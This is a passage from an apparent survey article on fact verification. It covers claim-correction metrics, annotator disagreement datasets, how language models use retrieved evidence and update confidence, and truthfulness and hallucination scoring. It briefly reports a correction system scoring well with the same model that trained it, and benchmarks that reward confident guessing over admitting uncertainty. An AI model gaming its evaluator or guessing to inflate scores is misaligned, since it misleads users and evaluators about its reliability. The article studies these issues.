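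### Measuring a correction

Human ratings are expensive, so Thorne and Vlachos also used SARI, a measure from research on simplifying text. SARI compares the output with both the original claim and the reference correction:

SARI = (F1 of kept phrases + F1 of added phrases + precision of deleted phrases) / 3

F1 combines precision and recall, here measured against the reference correction. The best masking system scored 0.478, which is 0.125 above the earlier system's 0.353. Here is how SARI would score three outputs for the claim about France, counting only single words:

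| Output | Kept | Added | Deleted | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France is in Europe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| France is a republic | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| France is in South America | 0.75 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

The last output is the original false claim. It scores higher than a true sentence because a system that deletes nothing makes no wrong deletions. *CECOR* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on Thorne and Vlachos's data, where leaving every claim unchanged scored 56 out of 100. Thorne and Vlachos had found a correlation of 0.91 between SARI and their raters' judgements of whether systems corrected the error, but they hadn't included a system that changes nothing.

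Zhu and colleagues also asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge the corrections. It gave unchanged claims 0.10 and the researchers' best system 0.94, although that system's SARI was slightly below the score for leaving claims unchanged. The researchers had trained the system on true claims into which they inserted errors one reasoning step at a time, and then by reinforcement learning with rewards from GPT-4o-mini, so the system was trained to score well with the same model that judged it. On two harder datasets they added judges from DeepSeek and Google, and neither scored the system higher than GPT-4o-mini correcting claims with no examples in its prompt.

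Santra and colleagues returned to masking in 2026, using general-purpose language models with no training for the task. Their best version scored 50.7 on SARI with retrieved evidence, compared with 35.0 for Thorne and Vlachos's method in the same tests. It generates several candidate corrections and selects the one with the highest average of two scores, one for agreement with the evidence and one for similarity to the original claim. For "The Giver is a TV show", the unchanged claim scored higher (0.99) than the correct "The Giver is a film" (0.88), so it was selected. The method also changed "LinkedIn is based in Spain" to "LinkedIn is not based in Spain", which is true but adds no information beyond the verdict Refuted.

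These FEVER results all measure how well a system undoes changes that annotators made on purpose. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, looked at 234 corrections published by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei and found many other kinds of slips, such as "per barrel" for "per gallon" or a name written with incorrect characters that are pronounced the same way. They then planted similar errors in news articles and asked language models to find them without looking anything up. GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of only 52%, which matters because a correction system can't repair an error it hasn't located. Newer models, or GPT-5.4 with a search tool, might do better.

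Researchers have also moved from single sentences to longer texts. *CLFEC* (2026) covers whole paragraphs of professional Chinese writing. One of its prompts includes an instruction to make no correction if the original is vague or ambiguous. This is a cautious rule for an editor, but it doesn't help someone reading a vague claim.

### When readers of the same evidence disagree

AmbiFC, a dataset built around such claims, has about 10,000 claims checked against 50,000 passages from 5,000 Wikipedia pages. The team collected the Wikipedia text in May 2020, and *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) described an early version while Thorne was still at Cambridge, before he joined KAIST.

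The claims come from yes-or-no questions that people typed into a search engine. Annotators turned each question into a statement with as few changes as possible, so "Is sweet Italian sausage the same as mild?" became "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild." Annotators therefore didn't have to invent false claims, a task that had produced the giveaway wording in FEVER. Other annotators read the relevant Wikipedia page section by section. Two people labelled each section, and three more labelled it if either of the first two found evidence.

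Agreement between annotators was much lower than in FEVER, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.361 compared with 0.684. The task was also different enough that a FEVER-trained model's F1 for picking out evidence fell from 75.4% on FEVER to 19.8% on the new data.

Some of the disagreement comes from underspecified claims, which leave out something needed to settle them. One claim in the dataset is "you can get held back in 7th grade". According to the Wikipedia passage, Norway, Denmark and Sweden don't allow this, while Germany, Italy and several other countries do. An annotator who takes the claim to mean "somewhere" would choose Supported, one who takes it as a general rule would choose Refuted, and one who thinks it depends on the country might choose NotEnoughInfo (called "neutral" in this dataset). In 15% of cases, one section supported the claim and another refuted it, often because the answer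 varied by place or time.

Annotators also disagree when a claim requires probabilistic reasoning. If a passage reports that an actor left a film set in an ambulance, it makes the claim that the actor was injured likely without stating it. Annotators differ on how likely a claim must be to count as supported.

In 2021, Thorne and colleagues reduced these splits between annotators to one verdict, using a program called MACE that estimates how reliable each annotator is. The version published in 2024 keeps the splits as soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each verdict. If three of five annotators choose Supported, one chooses Refuted and one chooses NotEnoughInfo, the soft label is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

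A model can then be scored on how far its distribution is from the annotators'. One simple measure adds up the absolute differences and halves the total. A model that assigns all its probability to Supported, (1, 0, 0), is 0.4 away from this soft label, while a model that assigns (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is only 0.1 away. Ordinary accuracy counts both as correct, since Supported is the top answer in each case.

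The best model for AmbiFC was trained on the distribution of annotators' labels both for choosing sentences and for predicting the verdict. Training on ambiguous examples also helped models with underspecified and similar claims, so discarding disputed examples, as dataset builders often do, would have removed useful training data.

### Whether language models reproduce the split

In *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, Lee, An and Thorne (2023) tested whether a language model that has never seen soft labels can still reflect human disagreement, for instance by giving different answers when asked repeatedly. They used NLI, the part of fact verification that compares two texts. Their main dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 people's judgements for each item. The majority disagreed with the original label on 22% of items.

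They estimated a model's distribution of answers in two ways. For Monte Carlo estimation, they asked the model the same question many times, up to 500 in the main experiments, and counted the answers, treating each reply like one annotator's. For log probability estimation, they asked once and used the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers. For example, if the model gives "1" a probability of 0.60, "2" 0.15 and "3" 0.05, with the rest going to irrelevant words, dividing each by their total of 0.80 gives 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06.

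To compare a model's distribution p with the human distribution q, they used the Jensen-Shannon distance:

JSD(p, q) = √[(KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m)) / 2], where m = (p + q) / 2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. A JSD of 0 means the model's distribution is identical to the human one. In the table below, the first two columns show average results across ChaosNLI's three parts, and the last two cover the 100 items on which people disagreed most.

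| Model | Accuracy (%) | JSD | Accuracy, most disputed (%) | JSD, most disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 75.1 | 0.233 | 52.0 | 0.300 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 67.5 | 0.325 | 50.0 | 0.435 |
| Stable Vicuna | 45.1 | 0.334 | 42.7 | 0.189 |

GPT-3 was by far the largest of the three models, but it was less accurate than Flan-T5-XXL and further from the human distribution. Flan-T5-XXL had some NLI examples in its training data. GPT-3 was nearly certain of most of its answers, even on items that divided people. Stable Vicuna came closest to people on the most disputed items, but only because it was unsure about almost everything. A model's distance from human opinion therefore means little unless one also looks at its accuracy.

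The estimation method can matter as much as the model. In a smaller trial, Stable Vicuna's distance was 0.328 when Lee and colleagues used its probabilities and 0.504 when they sampled its answers.

These models date from 2022 and 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so the scores don't show how well today's models represent disagreement. The measurement problems would also affect a new test.

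### Disagreement or mistakes

Soft labels are worth learning only if annotators had reasons to disagree. If the dissenting answers are mostly mistakes, a model trained on the labels learns to reproduce them.

Thorne and colleagues checked about 12,500 of the annotations by hand and found that only 3.2% broke the guidelines. If five people labeled the same section and each had a 3.2% chance of making an error, about 15% of such sections would contain at least one. The true figure is probably lower, because the team checked careless annotators more often.

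The pattern of disagreement is better evidence that it reflects more than annotator error. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos (2025), in *DIS2DIS*, report that the 2024 analysis of AmbiFC found a statistically significant link between annotator agreement and the kinds of inference a claim requires, and also linked disagreement to how certain the annotators were. Random mistakes would not vary with the wording of the claims in this way. But difficult wording could also cause more mistakes, so the pattern doesn't rule out error entirely.

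Other studies had similar findings. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) found that individual annotators can recognise ambiguity in NLI examples and that this ambiguity explains much of the variation in their labels. In *VeriTrail* (2025), annotator agreement fell to 0.38 (where 1 is perfect) for claims that at least one annotator had marked as uncertain.

It is hard to tell whether a particular claim needs correcting or the evidence on it conflicts. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used language models to flag suspicious examples in fact verification datasets, and five of its authors then sorted these into wrong labels and ambiguous cases. They found both kinds, but agreed only 52.4% of the time.

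### Spelling out the ambiguity

Even an accurate soft label isn't much use to someone who wants to know whether a claim is true, because knowing that 60% of annotators would call it Supported doesn't explain what they disagreed about. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues address this by using a model to describe which pieces of evidence conflict.

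Staliūnaitė and Vlachos address the ambiguity that soft labels capture, but they do so by rewriting claims, as in error correction. They took the AmbiFC claims that divided annotators most and asked people to rewrite them until the evidence clearly supported them. One claim was that the king of Cambodia "does have power". According to the evidence, the king has no political power, but Norodom Sihanouk, a former king, had great influence. The rewritten claim states both facts, so a reader can see that the disagreement was about the word "power".

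People also found this difficult. In a screening question, the claim was that gold is the highest award an album can get, and the evidence listed platinum, multi-platinum and finally diamond. About a fifth of the rewrites gave platinum or multi-platinum as the highest award instead of diamond. The researchers therefore passed each rewrite to another annotator, for up to three rounds, until someone judged it Supported. About half of the claims needed only one edit.

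The resulting dataset has 1,501 items. Human judges looked at rewrites of only 27 claims and found that the best model trained on the dataset resolved the ambiguity 72% of the time. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos don't intend the rewrite to recover what the original speaker meant. If a politician had claimed that the king holds political power, the rewrite would be a well-supported sentence that contradicts the claim, and a reader who saw only the rewrite wouldn't know that the politician had been wrong.

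## How language models use evidence, and what that says about truthful AI

A language model can answer some questions, such as what the capital of France is, using information stored in its parameters during training. It can also use its context, the text supplied with the question, such as a Wikipedia page. A correct FEVER verdict doesn't show which source the model relied on. Thorne's group at KAIST ran several experiments on how models combine the two.

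A model's stored knowledge is weakest for facts that rarely appear in its training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Retrieval helps because a system can look up the birthday and give the model the page. People can also correct the page without retraining the model, and read it to check an answer. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also applies to models with retrieval, so looking things up reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

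### Right verdicts without the right page

*KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020), which Thorne co-authored, converted eleven datasets, including FEVER and several sets of questions, to one format and matched them to a single copy of Wikipedia. It compared models that received only the claim or question, and so had to rely on stored knowledge, with models that also received retrieved passages. The table shows the FEVER results. Its last column counts a correct verdict only if the system also ranked the right Wikipedia page or pages first.

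| System | Retrieval | Right verdict (%) | Right verdict and page (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | No | 76.3 | – |
| BART | No | 78.9 | – |
| BART with a separate retriever | Yes | 86.7 | 47.7 |
| RAG (retriever and BART trained together) | Yes | 86.3 | 53.5 |
| BERT with a separate retriever | Yes | 69.7 | 58.6 |

Without retrieving any evidence, BART correctly labeled 79% of the claims in KILT. Guessing would get about 50%, because KILT leaves out NotEnoughInfo claims, and much of the difference could come from cues in the claims' wording rather than from knowledge. Retrieval added only about eight points. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches whose wording is less likely to give away the answer, BART answered 21.8% correctly without retrieval, and RAG, which uses retrieval, answered 44.4% correctly.

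For 39% of the FEVER claims, BART with a retriever gave the right verdict without ranking the correct page first. Some of those verdicts may have come from another page that states the same fact, since Petroni and colleagues acknowledge that their list of correct pages is incomplete. Still, the system with the least accurate verdicts in the table was the best at giving a right verdict together with its source, so someone choosing a fact-checking system by accuracy alone would have ranked it last.

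### When extra text makes answers worse

Retrieved text can also mislead a model that would otherwise have answered correctly. Oh and Thorne studied this in *Detrimental Contexts in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2023), using Fusion-in-Decoder, a 2020 model that reads many passages at once and ignores their order. They first gave it a passage containing the answer, then added up to four others. Adding four random passages made 2.0% of its correct answers wrong, compared with 15.9% when the four passages shared words with the question but lacked the answer.

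They then added real retrieval results one passage at a time, up to 100, and recorded when the answer became right or wrong. With one retriever, the model answered 52.5% of Natural Questions correctly after all 100 passages, but it had been right at some point on 62.3%. Removing the passages after which the answer went from right to wrong or stayed wrong raised the final score to 61.8%.

The abstract reports a 10% improvement on two datasets. With 100 passages, only this combination of retriever and dataset came close to that, and the other five combinations gained between 2.3 and 5.4 points. Gains were larger when the model received only five passages, at about 12 points on Natural Questions and 8 on TriviaQA.

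A working system could not do any of this, because identifying the harmful passages required knowing the answers. Oh and Thorne trained classifiers to recognise these passages from the text, but the classifiers were right only 74% to 76% of the time, and calling every passage helpful would have scored 77%. They also read 100 cases of apparent harm and found that in 51 the new answer was acceptable, for example because it used a different spelling. When they had language models judge whether answers were equivalent, a gap of about nine points remained between how often the model was right at some point and how often it was right at the end. Part of that gap may be luck, since a model that gets up to 100 attempts will sometimes give the right answer by chance.

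Even a passage that contains the answer may not be the most useful text. In *Knowledge Corpus Error in Question Answering*, Lee, Oh and Thorne (2023) showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1 each question and asked them to paraphrase passages that people had marked as containing the answer. The same two models then answered from either the original or the paraphrase. Paraphrases helped on three of four datasets. The abstract reports a gain of 10% to 13%, which appears to be relative, because the average gains in the results table are between 3 and 8 percentage points. On the fourth dataset, QASC, accuracy fell by 7 points.

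The paper's explanation is that searching an existing collection can't turn up better passages that nobody has written. But a model that sees the question while paraphrasing a passage can also add part of the answer. One question was whether Bruce Lee was absent from his university's 1964 graduation. According to the original passage, he dropped out early that year, and Claude's paraphrase added that he probably did not attend. This inference is reasonable and helps the next model, but it isn't in the source. That would be a problem for fact verification (though the paper doesn't discuss it), because a claim could be labelled Supported based on something a language model had written.

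### How evidence should change confidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, looked at confidence as well as answers. They started from Bayesian epistemology, which treats a belief as a probability and has rules for how evidence should change it. If H is a hypothesis and E is a piece of evidence, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of H as

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) P(not H)]

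Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to the claim that a river flows through a certain city, and is then given a passage. How that probability should change depends on how likely the model was to encounter such a passage if the claim is true, compared with if it is false.

| Passage | Likelihood if right | Likelihood if wrong | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the answer | 0.6 | 0.2 | 82% |
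| Supports it strongly | 0.9 | 0.1 | 93% |
| Contradicts it | 0.2 | 0.6 | 33% |
| Is about something else | 0.3 | 0.3 | 60% |

Kim and colleagues tested only the direction in which confidence changes. It should rise with supporting evidence, rise more with stronger evidence, fall with contrary evidence and stay the same with irrelevant text.

They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on science questions (SciQ), trivia questions (TriviaQA) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each question came with its original evidence, one of five altered versions of that evidence, or no evidence. They measured confidence by asking the model for a number, by reading the probability it assigned to its answer, and by checking how often several sampled answers agreed. The table shows stated confidence and accuracy on the science questions, in percent.

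| Evidence | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 67.0 | 92.5 | 73.0 |
| Original | 94.3 | 84.1 | 98.6 | 91.5 |
| Half of the original | 92.8 | 77.0 | 94.8 | 82.0 |
| Original plus false sentences | 94.5 | 84.7 | 97.7 | 90.5 |
| False sentences only | 82.7 | 57.2 | 87.5 | 67.5 |
| Evidence for another question | 71.4 | 53.0 | 86.1 | 70.0 |
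| Right answer, bad reason | 83.5 | 85.4 | 90.2 | 88.0 |

Both models followed the rule for supporting evidence. With the original evidence, their confidence rose on all three datasets and by all three measures, and their accuracy rose too.

The models did not follow the rule for irrelevant text. GPT-3.5's confidence and accuracy both fell by 14 points when it was given evidence that belonged to another science question. When Kim and colleagues used text from a different field, such as a mathematics solution with a science question, the results were closer to those with no evidence. This fits Oh and Thorne's finding that random passages did little damage and related ones did much more. Search engines mostly return related text, which is the more harmful kind.

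The result for false evidence is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues report that false evidence had no significant effect on stated confidence (p = 0.99), although GPT-4o's confidence fell significantly. The p-value matches a test on only six averages, one for each combination of model and dataset. Confidence fell by two to five points in five of the six. In the sixth, GPT-3.5 on mathematics, confidence rose from 74% to 93%, almost exactly cancelling the five falls, while accuracy dropped from 8% to 2%.

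The study measured a model's confidence in whichever answer it gave, and false evidence can change the answer, so this rise may not show that GPT-3.5 broke the rule for contrary evidence. It may have dropped its original answer, adopted the one in the false solution and been confident in that. In that case, its mistake would be accepting the false solution as correct. A proper test of the rule would measure the model's confidence in its original answer both before and after it is given the evidence.

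Mixing false sentences with the original evidence barely affected either model. They may have used stored knowledge to tell which sentences were true. That is useful in an exam but less so when sources really disagree, as they often do in AmbiFC, because readers can't tell from a model's report of 98% confidence that the sources conflict.

The last row of the table covers passages that reach the right answer by guesswork or vague memory. Both models used the answer, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 15 points, but their stated confidence fell slightly. That looks like an appropriate response to a bad argument, but the probability GPT-4o assigned to its answers rose from 62% to 83%, as if the evidence were good.

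A separate test on the science questions varied how reliable the evidence was, for instance by attributing it to an authoritative source or an anonymous post. Stated confidence was higher with the stronger evidence, but accuracy was sometimes lower with the more authoritative or more detailed passage.

An earlier study, Kim and Thorne's *Epistemology of Language Models* (2024), tested which beliefs a model gives up when an observation contradicts them. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that people protect central beliefs, such as well-established science, and revise less important ones first. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws, looked for another planet and found Neptune. Kim and Thorne wrote 1,709 cases of this kind with help from GPT-3.5. When they asked GPT-4 for the best explanation of an observation, its answer kept the scientific fact in 79.5%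 of cases. When they asked it which of two statements to revise, it kept the fact in only 15.6%. For example, when told that someone had observed a kidney outside the abdomen, it chose to revise the anatomical fact rather than treat the observation as a mistake.

The wording may explain some of that difference. In the revision task, protecting the science meant choosing to revise a statement like "There is no misidentification or mistake in observation", which is a confusing thing to ask. People also found this task harder, but all five who tried it protected the science more often than the models they were compared with.

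### Results from 2026

All the models in the KAIST experiments are now old. Filbry (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, reports that language models still generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs from their context, but do far better when they can reason at length and run code. With those tools they can approximate answers that have no exact formula. Running code helps with the arithmetic but not with judging how far to trust a passage, which is where many of the KAIST failures seem to begin.

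In *BayesBench*, Jiang and Efroni (2026) gave seven smaller models evidence over several turns of conversation. Larger models inferred hidden quantities better, sometimes matching the exact Bayesian answer, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that large models roughly follow Bayes' rule when they judge a simulated criminal case, but that the order of the evidence affects their judgments. Under Bayes' rule, the order of independent evidence shouldn't matter, because each piece multiplies the odds. Starting from odds of 1.5 to 1, evidence worth a factor of 3 and evidence worth a factor of 1.2 give 5.4 to 1 in either order. Yet the models became much less likely to convict when weak evidence followed strong evidence, even when they were instructed to follow Bayes' rule.

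### Truthful, honest and supported

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a truthful system as one that avoids stating falsehoods and an honest system as one that states only what it believes. Whether a model believes what it states therefore matters only for honesty, and an honest system can still be wrong if its beliefs are wrong.

They recommend holding AI systems to truthfulness first. Checking honesty requires knowing what a system believes, and it is unclear whether some systems have beliefs at all. An honesty rule also creates an incentive for false beliefs, because a system rewarded for both honesty and a useful falsehood can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. The KAIST results add to the doubt about whether systems have beliefs, although neither group makes the connection. GPT-4o's confidence went up or down depending on how the researchers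 measured it, and GPT-4's answers protected science or gave it up depending on the question. Anyone testing these models for honesty would have to decide which measurement or answer reflected what the model believed.

FEVER-style verification measures whether a source supports a statement, which is different from whether the statement is true or honest. This comparison is an inference, since neither Thorne nor Evans and colleagues make it. Suppose a Wikipedia page gives the wrong opening year for a bridge and a model repeats it. The statement is supported but false. If the model's stored knowledge points to the right year, the statement may not be honest either.

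Checking whether evidence supports a claim is still useful, because it doesn't require identifying a model's beliefs and it gives people a passage they can inspect. Researchers already use such checks on model output. VeriTrail (2025) compares claims in generated text with the source material, and the AVeriTeC organisers use a language model to judge whether a system's evidence supports each reference fact. Evans and colleagues list retrieving facts from trusted sources among the ways to make AI more truthful. They propose a standard short of perfection, under which AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. A model that contradicts a page it has just read would often fail that standard, and a verification system could catch the contradiction.

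The main weakness of this kind of check is that it can be no better than its source. Evans and colleagues raise a related worry, that political interests could take over whatever body decides what counts as true, or that its past decisions could become dogma. They would let AI systems state minority views if they add suitable caveats. A check against one encyclopedia has no obvious way to allow for that, because it would mark a claim as Refuted for contradicting a page even if the page is out of date.

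A supported statement can also mislead by leaving things out. Evans and colleagues suggest that users ask follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would change their mind. This only works if the system answers truthfully, and a verdict on the original statement doesn't help with that.

### Credit for not knowing

FEVER gives a system credit for answering NotEnoughInfo when the evidence is insufficient. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of language models give no credit for admitting uncertainty, and that this is why hallucination persists after developers try to train it away. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it is unsure.

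NotEnoughInfo is a judgement about the source, and a system can be certain of it, so the label doesn't solve this problem. FEVER doesn't penalise wrong verdicts either, so a system that gives Supported a 40% probability and each alternative 30% should still answer Supported, provided it has the evidence. By Kalai and colleagues' reasoning, FEVER rewards guessing too, though this is an inference, since they don't discuss FEVER. KILT dropped the NotEnoughInfo claims altogether because they had no evidence to match to its copy of Wikipedia.

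The testing firm Artificial Analysis designed its test of factual questions, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), to discourage guessing. The test subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, and subtracts nothing for declining to answer. Guessing therefore improves a model's expected score only if the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. When the test launched, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one.

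Artificial Analysis defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the share of the questions it can't answer correctly where it guesses instead of declining. The lowest rate on the firm's leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that almost always declines when it can't answer correctly. The next lowest rates were 12% and 13%.

These rates don't show how often a model is wrong overall. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the same leaderboard, 67%, and a net score of 43. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it answered about 24% of questions wrongly and declined about 9%. Its hallucination rate would then be roughly 73%, even though its net score was within a point of the best. A model can get a low rate just by often declining to answer, much as a FEVER system can score points by always answering NotEnoughInfo.
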